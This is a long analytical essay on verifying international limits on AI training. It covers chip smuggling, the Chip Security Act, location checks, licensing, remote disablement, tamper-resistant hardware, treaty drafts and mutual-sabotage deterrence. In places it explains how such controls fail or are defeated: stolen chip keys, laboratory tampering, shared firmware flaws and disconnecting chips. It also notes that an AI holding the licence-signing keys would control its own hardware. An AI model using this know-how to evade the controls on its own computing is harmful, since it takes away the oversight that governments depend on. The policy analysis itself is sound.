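Advanced AI chips resemble enriched uranium in the ways that matter most for counting, because both are hard to make and a large project needs a lot of them. The supply of chips is in some respects more concentrated, since many countries mine uranium.

Baker is cautiously optimistic for this reason. He considers only rules on large-scale training with specialized chips, and finds that most likely objections resemble ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. Nearly all states disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the two superpowers told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. The IAEA's verification budget was only about $150 million in 2022. But his conclusion depends on two large preparations: affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system with enough authority to expand when governments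 want more.

The analogy is weaker in three other respects. First, an inspector with the right instrument can tell civilian nuclear fuel from bomb material, because the reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5% and weapons need about 90%. No such test can distinguish civilian AI chips from those used in a secret project, and the civilian market for them is vast. Second, enriched uranium stays scarce, while anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, so finding a project after its first success would achieve much less. Third, physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a given model.

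Daley warned in August 2026 that a country leading in AI would have little reason to let anyone monitor it if its lead could bring lasting dominance. Some nuclear agreements, by contrast, worked because both sides accepted rough equality. He thinks an agreement to give notice of large training runs is most plausible when neither side expects a small lead to last.

His main claim is that in AI, solving one familiar verification problem can worsen another. More access gives more assurance but exposes more secrets. If the parties restrict access to protect secrets, the remaining doubt gives domestic opponents a reason to demand more access. Better AI analysis worsens this conflict because it finds more violations in a given set of records but also reveals more about everything else. Baker may underestimate this effect because he evaluates the obstacles mostly one at a time.

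This is a serious problem for using aligned AI, because a capable AI might work out what kind of model a data center's owner is training from electricity records that show a human inspector only whether the data center is running. Inspection in a sealed room would largely avoid the problem, but each government can still analyze satellite images and trade records with its own AI, without limits on what the AI learns.

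*Trust, but P(verify)*, by the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon (2026), objects that writers on AI who cite the nuclear precedent often treat the IAEA's work and verification between rivals as the same thing. The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear programs inside a country stay civilian. In arms control, states check each other's compliance with limits they have negotiated.

The difference matters because the NPT let five states, including the United States and China, keep their nuclear weapons. The IAEA has never had to verify that either country has no secret weapons program. A treaty against unauthorized training runs would need to apply inspections as broad as the IAEA's to the countries that have so far accepted only the narrower kind, and nuclear history has no example of this.

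Panda and McKeon also warn against designing verification around the worst imaginable case, and urge experts to settle definitions and do the technical work before a political opportunity appears. They expect politics to remain the main obstacle, as it was for nuclear weapons. One precedent they cite is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two treaties limiting the size of such explosions had gone unratified since the 1970s, partly because of doubts about verification. Both entered into force in 1990.

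## Experience with chip tracking, licensing and remote disablement

States that refused to give up secret weapons programs have mostly faced sanctions or military strikes. AI chips may allow gentler enforcement, because they can run security software and only a few companies make them. A manufacturer could build chips that report their approximate location, or that stop working unless someone renews their license. A government could then halt a forbidden project without attacking the data center, and perhaps without knowing its location.

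Chip tracking, licensing and remote disablement are still mostly proposals. Practical experience comes mainly from American export controls, under which chips have proved hard to track after the first sale.

### How well export controls have worked

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. The range is wide because little is known about where exported chips end up.

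Prosecutors have dealt with only part of this trade. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026 against eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty. In each case, the first buyer acquired the chips legally from an American supplier, and intermediaries diverted them later. In a larger case, the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet.

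If an H100-equivalent costs $40,000, including its share of the server, these five cases cover about 87,000 of them, or 13% of Epoch AI's median estimate. That 13% is a high estimate, because most of the charges are unproven and some shipments may be too recent for Epoch AI's estimate to include. Prosecution also comes late, because a single project with that many chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month, long before a court reached a verdict.

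Insiders are another weakness. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over the alleged illegal sale of high-end servers to Chinese customers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure" in a scheme involving 130 servers. At eight chips per server, that is only about 1,000 chips, but a manager at that level could also help falsify the sales records that inspectors would rely on.

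Nvidia's own inspections have had mixed results. According to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Huang told senators on December 3, 2026 that Nvidia's inspectors had the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang now accepts that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang maintains that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them.

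Lawmakers doubt that Nvidia looked hard enough for violations. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator wants to see the Commerce Department's letters to the company. Whatever the letters contain, the seller is a poor choice as the only inspector because it loses a customer whenever it finds a violation.

Labels aren't reliable evidence either. U.S. case records describe relabeled goods and an inspection involving 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Inspectors therefore need a way to identify the chip itself.

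The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces US export controls. CNAS reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, where several of the alleged smuggling routes run. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) contrasts the hundreds of millions of dollars in the smuggling cases with the agency's much smaller funding. An AI system could read every export document BIS holds and rank the warehouses for this officer to visit, but a person would still have to inspect the crates.

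Export controls also leave a gap that doesn't involve smuggling. A Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign data center and use them remotely while the chips remain at their documented location. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has issued rules on such access, which particularly affect Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

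### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make chips easier to trace. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on March 26, 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). The vote was 42–0, according to the legislative news site Legis1.

A June 2026 version of the *Chip Security Act*, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. The original bill defined the term broadly enough to include software, hardware and physical security (AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025)).

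The practical effect would depend on what the department accepts. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three options: facility inspections, company statements, and signals that a chip sends when it comes online. Signals would be a large change from the present system, while company statements would add little to it.

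The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Three companies that wrote to Congress in favor of the bill, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, also have an interest in the outcome because they develop location technology.

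On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defense bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the other bills would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict equipment for making advanced chips. None of the three bills had become law by December 4, though Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

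### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already has a tool that can do some of what the act requires. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, is free software that customers use to monitor their chips. It estimates the chips' location from data the servers report and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

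On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies could then use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement. That is a useful trial but a small part of the market. The requirement also applies only to customers who deal openly with Nvidia. Smugglers have no reason to install the software, so a missing report would be informative only if every chip had to send one.

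### How location verification works

A stronger version would time a signed reply from the chip:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip and gives the verifier a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
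4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
5. The verifier calculates how far away the chip could be, and repeats the test from other servers to narrow down the area.

The delay before a chip's reply limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a correct reply after 10 milliseconds. That time includes the trip in both directions, so the chip can be at most 10 × 300 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometers away. Light in glass fiber travels at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the whole connection uses fiber, the limit falls to 1,000 kilometers. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds by any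 route. The verifier can therefore rule out Hainan and mainland China without learning which building the chip is in.

Slow connections make the result less useful. If the reply took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometers away, a range that includes much of China, but it might still be in Malaysia behind a congested network. Delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. The verifier therefore needs servers near the chips it wants to check, and has to treat a slow reply as a reason to ask further questions.

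*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies the secret key as the main security problem. Anyone who extracted it could impersonate the chip from another location, and the response timing would look correct. Scher and Thiergart propose building better-protected keys into new chips or adding a second, secure processor beside existing ones.

Location checks mostly help by reducing the number of chips that inspectors have to investigate. An expert quoted by Reuters described sorting chips into those that very likely haven't been smuggled and those that warrant investigation. Suppose a country has exported a million chips and smugglers have diverted 20,000 of them. If all the smuggled chips fail the check and 97% of the other chips pass, inspectors are left with 49,400 chips to investigate, about 40% of them smuggled. An AI analyst could narrow the list further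 by comparing it with repair records and network faults.

Reuters reported in 2025 that independent experts agreed with Foster that much of the technology needed to track chips was already built into Nvidia's products. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them against theft (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). However, Alphabet controls the data centers that house its chips, so its system does not have to resist tampering by a hostile owner with laboratory equipment.

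Location checks do nothing about remote use, because a rented chip passes every test wherever its user is.

### Offline licensing

Offline licensing would do more than locate a chip, because a chip without a valid licence would stop or slow down:

1. The chip contains the licensing body's public key and a protected counter, which measures elapsed time or completed work.
2. The licensing body signs a licence for that particular chip and a limited amount of use.
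3. The operator loads the licence by any convenient route. The chip needs no permanent internet connection, which is why the method is called offline.
4. The chip checks that the signature is genuine and that nobody has used the licence before.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence.

A smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out, even if nobody had noticed the theft. A 90-day licence might not expire in time, because a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents can complete 10^26 operations in 29 days. If the licensing body instead allowed each chip 10^20 operations, the project would use up its licences in about three days, with only a tenth of the run finished. A violator with a million chips could still finish the run on the licences it already had, so this method works best when other measures keep the number of diverted chips low.

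Short licences burden honest operators. An operator with a million chips would need about 350,000 renewals a day. Computers can easily issue that many, but a failure at the licensing body could stop lawful data centers worldwide within days. The body could issue reserve licences to guard against this, but they would also help anyone who stole the chips.

In 2024 James Petrie, a researcher on chip security, proposed a minimal version of chip licensing that manufacturers could deliver as an update to firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features. Petrie thought some existing chips might support licensing within a year, but acknowledged that this version would be vulnerable to physical attacks. Legislation is also at an early stage. In 2025 Foster planned a bill to prevent unlicensed chips from starting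 up, which he recognized would be technically harder than checking their location. He now intends to introduce stricter legislation in 2027 requiring a licence to operate advanced chips.

### Remote disablement

A chip with remote disablement works normally for its users until an authority sends it a signed shutdown command over the network. The chip checks the signature, then shuts down.

Remote disablement is convenient for stopping a known data center that breaks the rules, but it does little against a covert project. The authority has to know which chips to stop, and an operator can block the command by disconnecting them. With licensing, by contrast, disconnecting a chip only prevents it from receiving new licences.

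If the network goes down, a licensed chip eventually stops, while one that must receive a stop command keeps running. Licensing is therefore better for catching hidden projects, and remote disablement is less likely to interrupt a hospital's computers by accident. An authority could combine the two methods by issuing long licences in normal times and shortening them during an investigation.

### Hardware that enforces detailed rules

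Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a more ambitious design than a switch that turns chips on and off. They would put a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could record samples of the AI chip's memory or restrict that chip's connections to other chips. An agreement could then let a company serve customers but prevent it from linking thousands of chips for a large training run. Operators could also prove that they had followed the rules without handing over their data.

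In *Part III* of a series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe flexHEGs as a proposed technology. Security modules and tamper-resistant enclosures with some of the necessary features already exist, but commercial versions are often not secure enough for use between rival states. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEGs in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

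By December 2026 the mechanisms had reached very different stages.

| Mechanism | In use on AI chips | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Location software | Fleet Intelligence, on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips | Coverage of owners who don't cooperate |
| Compulsory location checks | None, though much of the technology is reportedly present | A law, nearby servers and well-protected keys |
| Offline licensing | None publicly known | A tested version of the firmware design, then stronger hardware |
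| Remote disablement | None publicly known, and Nvidia denies having it | Agreement on who may send the command |
| FlexHEGs | None, though some components exist | A complete device that rival states trust |

### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia has publicly opposed the stronger measures. In an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips contain none of these and should not, because a secret or compulsory control creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws. He did not object to software that customers choose to install, such as a tool for finding a lost phone.

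Reber's argument is strong against remote disablement but weaker against location checks, because a chip can respond to a timing test without accepting commands or revealing any data. Nvidia's new policy also makes his distinction less clear, since neoclouds outside the United States will no longer be able to choose whether to use Fleet Intelligence.

The post came days after China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features but published no proof of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that one existed. The proposal to add tracking features was therefore enough to give China a reason to distrust chips that did not have them.

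Such suspicions are not absurd. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They expect a subtle flaw in a physical enclosure to be even harder to spot than one in an encryption method, because the ways to prove an enclosure secure are less established.

They suggest that rival states could review an open design together, with a written justification for every choice, or create a new one from scratch. The states could also pass each instruction through two guarantee processors, one from each side, and lock the device if the results differ. The second processor might raise the added cost from perhaps 5% of the chip's price to 10%. Inspectors would then take some finished devices apart. If they examined one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one device from a compromised batch of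 1,000.

An aligned AI could help with these reviews and with other verification tools, but AI also makes the threat worse. A violator might have a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos, and such a model can probably find flaws in chip firmware too.

### Who holds the switch

Even a perfectly secure licensing system would give enormous power to whoever issues the licences. If the United States alone signed the licences, it could threaten to stop another country's hospitals, banks and military planning during an unrelated dispute. Aarne and Petrie suggest one arrangement in which each side would build protective enclosures for the other's chips, but they reject it for the guarantee processor because the builder could insert a flaw and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

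Several parties could share control of licensing. Suppose there are five keyholders and a licence needs signatures from any three. If a spy has an independent 5% chance of obtaining each key, the chance of obtaining at least three is about 0.1%, compared with 5% with a single key. But the same rule lets any three keyholders block a licence. If each has an independent 30% chance of refusing for political reasons, lawful operators would go without licences about 16% of the time. The parties could reduce that risk by agreeing on a minimum level of service that nobody may cut off, similar to the "baseline ruleset" that Aarne and Petrie discuss.

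An AI could handle routine license renewals, but holding the signing keys would give it control over the world's computing power, including the computers it runs on. It would be safer to let the AI recommend refusals and have the keyholders do the signing.

### Physical tampering

A well-funded state that owns a chip can attack its protection in a laboratory, with time and good equipment. The threat depends on whether the attack has to be repeated for each chip. If a technician needed a full day to defeat the protection on one chip, unlocking 100,000 chips would take 400 technicians about a year, and some chips would break. If the laboratory found a software flaw shared by every chip of the same model, it could unlock all of them quickly, and the manufacturer could not fix the flaw on chips whose owner refused updates.

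Aarne and Petrie point out that the amount of tampering needed also depends on the violation. An unauthorized frontier run would require many compromised chips, while stealing a finished model might require only one. Hardware locks are therefore more promising for limiting large training runs than for securing a dangerous model that already exists.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act accept that "no tool is foolproof" in a letter published by Senator Cotton's office. Imperfect tools are acceptable for export controls, which can be worthwhile if they make smuggling slower and more expensive. A treaty meant to prevent even one catastrophic training run would need more reliable tools.

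### The push toward Chinese chips

Chips that the US government can turn off remotely are hard to sell to buyers who aren't sure they can trust it, and those buyers may choose Chinese chips instead. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling the H200 there under licence, though it still earned $2.4 billion from weaker chips in the most recent quarter. Export restrictions and China's own industrial policy explain much of this, so it can't be blamed on tracking proposals alone.

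Supporters reply that verification could increase sales, because the United States could approve exports faster and in larger quantities if it trusted that the chips would stay where they were sent. This is plausible for countries such as Malaysia, where companies want American chips and mainly struggle to prove that they won't resell them, but much less plausible for China.

The measures therefore work better against some of the three kinds of target described at the start than others. They could control private companies that buy from cooperative suppliers and slow a state outside the agreement that depends on smuggled chips. But a state that makes its own chips can leave out the locks, and other governments could demand them only through an agreement to inspect both countries' factories.

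### Chips already in use

Laws cannot change chips that smugglers have already delivered. A manufacturer can send a firmware update, but a violator will not install it. Engineers can add a secure processor to an old chip only if the owner brings the chip to them, and most old chips lack an enclosure that detects tampering.

Replacing the chips that lack secure locks would take years. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and, starting two years from now, every new chip has a secure lock. By then, the unlocked stock will have grown to four times its present size. If 10% of those unlocked chips fail each year after that, in another four years they will make up only 4% of the world's AI computing power, but they will still have 2.6 times as much as all AI chips have today. If every new chip had a lock starting today, the unlocked stock after the same six years would be about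 a fifth as large.

The two-year delay is optimistic. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to write requirements, which might cover only location reports. A secure lock that rival states trusted would have to be designed, tested and jointly inspected before factories could mass-produce it.

Aarne and Petrie suggest registering existing stocks of powerful chips and watching for secret stockpiling, while probably exempting consumer graphics cards. Inspectors could count the old chips at registered sites and install network taps. Owners might also trade in their old chips for locked ones if the new chips were much faster. Intelligence services would still have to deal with chips that are already missing.

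## Treaty drafts and deterrence theory: what would follow a detected violation

When intelligence services find a hidden stock of chips, governments still have to decide how to respond. Whether the discovery deters the next violator depends on the response that violator expects.

Let *d* be the chance that other governments detect a forbidden project in time, *r* the chance that they respond once they have detected it, *C* what the response costs the violator, and *G* what the project is worth if nobody stops it. The threat deters a rational violator when

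*d* × *r* × *C* > (1 − *d* × *r*) × *G*

The left side is the expected loss from cheating. The right side is the expected gain, because the violator gets *G* only if detection or response fails. The condition is the earlier threshold of *G*/(*G* + *L*), with the chance of being caught in time split into the chance of detection and the chance of a response.

Suppose the project is worth 10 to the violator and the response would inflict a loss of 30. The threat deters the violator if the probability of detection, *d*, times the probability of a response to a warning, *r*, is above 25%. If inspectors detect half of all projects and governments respond to one warning in five, the expected loss is 3 and the expected gain is 9. If an aligned AI raised detection to 95%, the loss would be 5.7 and the gain 8.1, so cheating would still be worthwhile, as it would be even with perfect detection. But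 if governments responded to 60% of warnings, the original inspectors would be enough to deter the project, with an expected loss of 9 and a gain of 7.

Governments could also threaten a harsher response, but they are less likely to carry out a threat that could start a war, so the chance of a response (*r*) tends to fall as its cost to the violator (*C*) rises. If tripling *C* from 30 to 90 cut *r* from 20% to 5%, the violator's expected cost at 95% detection would fall from 5.7 to 4.3.

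### Responses in order of force

| Response | Effect on the project | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing licences and chips | Keeps the project from growing | Before the violator has the hardware |
| Cutting off cloud access | Stops work on rented chips at once | At any time, if the supplier cooperates |
| Sanctions | Make the project more expensive for the whole country | Over months or years |
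| Cyber sabotage | Delays work until the operator repairs the damage | While the site is being built or used |
| Military strikes | Destroy chips and buildings | Before anyone copies the finished model |

Remotely disabling chips that allow it would have nearly the same effect as cutting off cloud access. The mild responses work mostly on projects that are still buying equipment. Once a violator has enough chips to finish a run within weeks, sanctions are too slow, and only sabotage or a strike could stop the run. Early detection therefore improves *d* and, by letting governments choose a response they are more willing to use, also raises *r*. An AI that detects suspicious chip purchases may do more for deterrence than one that recognizes training runs in satellite images.

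Writers disagree about which responses to a violation count as drastic. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, treats trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council as the normal first steps, and counts cyber sabotage, seizures and airstrikes as drastic. Karnofsky also groups cyberattacks with military threats as a last resort. Supporters of mutual sabotage set the threshold higher, between disabling a rival's project and going to war over it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND set it lower and call even the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Yudkowsky would accept an airstrike on a data center if the rules had made clear to everyone in advance how to avoid one.

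### MIRI's draft agreement

The agreement would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. It has three limits:

- Nobody may conduct a training run above 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- Anyone planning a run above 10^22 operations must report it first and show officials the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.

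The first limit is below what developers already use. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods will make models of a given size more capable. The draft therefore also restricts some research. Clusters above the registration threshold of 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to be in monitored facilities.

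The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. A technical body would track chips and check how owners use them, but either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could act alone to tighten the limits for 30 days. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could accept the rules without joining, as it has done with the NPT.

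Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the Council agreed, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Separately, a member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

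These deadlines are short for diplomacy but long enough for a training run to finish. If the accuser waited five days for an explanation and one more for access, a cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^24 operations before anyone arrived. The draft still works fairly well in this case, because an unregistered cluster of that size is itself a violation, and inspectors would find the chips even if the operator had erased the data on them. A single run slightly above the limit is also unlikely to be catastrophic.

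The voting rule is a bigger weakness because it makes an inspection harder to authorize than an attack. Challenge inspections need the consent of every Council member, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. But any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement may take necessary and proportionate "Protective Actions", including sabotage and airstrikes, without that consent. The Council reviews these actions afterward, but since it works by consensus, a member that had ordered a strike could probably block a finding against itself.

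The companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a different draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a simple majority can order an inspection. This removes the veto but makes the great powers less likely to sign. Scher and colleagues say their own structure reflects geopolitical realities, and they partly compensate for it by letting the United States and China each run an independent verification effort with all the technical body's data.

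The members would also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate against it. This promise might matter in a dispute between members, but it would not bind a state outside the agreement. If that state had nuclear weapons, the members would have to guess how it would react to such an action.

### States that stay out or leave

An agreement that covers only the leading countries would give limited time before others catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

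In a post on countries that refuse to join, MIRI proposes rewards as well as penalties. Members would get access to the coalition's data centers for beneficial uses, and poorer countries would get technical help and pay less for monitoring. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, or rent members' chips for forbidden work. Members would ban imports of AI services from these countries and might arrest researchers who moved there to continue forbidden work. If a country still came close to building superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling the hardware.

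MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat such countries, but neither is very reassuring. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Iran's opponents had to sabotage its nuclear program repeatedly and then bomb it, which made it harder to monitor. The case for denying chips is stronger, because no outside country could make state-of-the-art AI hardware if the United States, China and their allies all refused to help.

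A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving, so withdrawal would not free it from the agreement's limits, which may discourage governments from signing. It is also unclear why a government determined to race would dismantle its data centers during those 12 months. Scher and colleagues mention further safeguards: mutual kill switches, licences that several countries must renew, and data centers in third countries, which could confiscate the chips.

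### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a treaty would be ineffective without a threat of force behind it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect rival states to pose that threat whether or not anyone signs a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side starts a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

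The argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons and dominate them completely.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise not to do so. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system.
3. They can sabotage the project, because frontier AI depends on huge data centers, fragile supply chains and companies with weak security.
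4. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to make a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of interventions that starts with espionage and covert sabotage and rises through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. To make the standoff less dangerous, they recommend that governments explain in advance how they might escalate, and build data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Governments could later add AI inspectors and off-switches under joint control. The inspectors would help prevent attacks based on mistaken suspicion, since a state that can check a rival's data center has less reason to sabotage it as a precaution.

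Strikes on data centers have already happened for other reasons. On March 1, 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The attacks caused regional outages. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data center in the Emirates but did not strike it. The episode shows that data centers are vulnerable to attack, but it is weak evidence about whether a government would attack a nuclear-armed rival's training run.

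### Critics of mutual sabotage

Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses its AI program whether it gives the program up voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it might as well try. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, also thinks the losses from sabotage would be too small to deter a determined state. The deterrence condition supports them. If a failed attempt costs only the money already spent, the violator should go ahead unless (1 − *d* × *r*) × *G* is smaller than that sum. Deterring a project worth 10 that costs 2 therefore requires a combined chance of detection and successful sabotage above 80%, compared with 25% in the earlier example, where the response added a penalty of 30.

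Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced ahead. They argue that the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that its refusal to negotiate would give other governments clear evidence of its intentions and justify stronger steps. If protection raised the project's cost from 2 to 4, the required chance would fall from 80% to 60%. But protection would also make sabotage less likely to succeed, so deterrence could end up stronger or weaker.

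Other critics doubt that states would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold points out that governments see little of each other's AI development and that sudden advances could surprise them. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a redline at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without people. Abecassis thinks such research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years according to most projections, and that greater transparency would let states set earlier redlines if it proved faster.

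They also argue that a redline can be vague. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining one, and nobody has taken down the US power grid that way. But a vague threat can more easily deter a visible act than a hidden one. Everyone would notice a national blackout, while the start of autonomous research inside a data center might look like ordinary work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a key assumption behind such deterrence schemes, that there is some level of AI progress others can observe and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human systems.

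Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that MAIM can work as nuclear deterrence has, because retaliation would be less reliable and victims might not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, which works even if nobody knows who did it. This is a good answer if sabotage only has to stop the project. But they also want early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and an anonymous failure that looks like a software fault would not do that.

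Their most general reply is that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it saw no other way to stop its rivals. Their advice on communication and inspection is therefore valuable even to someone who doubts that the threats will deter anyone. They hope the standoff will last some years, until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify better.

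### Data centers within the rival's reach

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, deliberately makes sabotage easier. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", each side could destroy the other's new computing power if the deal collapsed. Each would either hold kill switches for the other's new data centers or have those data centers built within its reach. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM. Unlike under MAIM, both governments would agree beforehand to be vulnerable.

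The plan needs this because it lets computing power keep growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapsed after several years, the resulting race would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal. A faster race could hardly make things worse if human extinction were almost certain without a deal, but if that risk were 10%, because there was too little compute for an intelligence explosion, the chips accumulated during the deal could raise it dramatically.

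If the scenario's initial 200 million H100-equivalents doubled every year for three years, the stock would reach 1.6 billion. Destroying everything built since the deal would cut it to an eighth. At the earlier rate of a sixfold slowdown for a tenfold cut, an intelligence explosion would then take about five times as long. It would last two and a half years instead of six months, perhaps enough time to negotiate a new deal. But nobody can destroy published algorithms, including those the parties had agreed were too dangerous to use.

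*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan covers destruction at length but includes almost nothing about settling disputes before it. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a joint ban. The critique asks whether the plan would mean regular crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis, and doubts that either government would put its economy at its rival's mercy on those terms.

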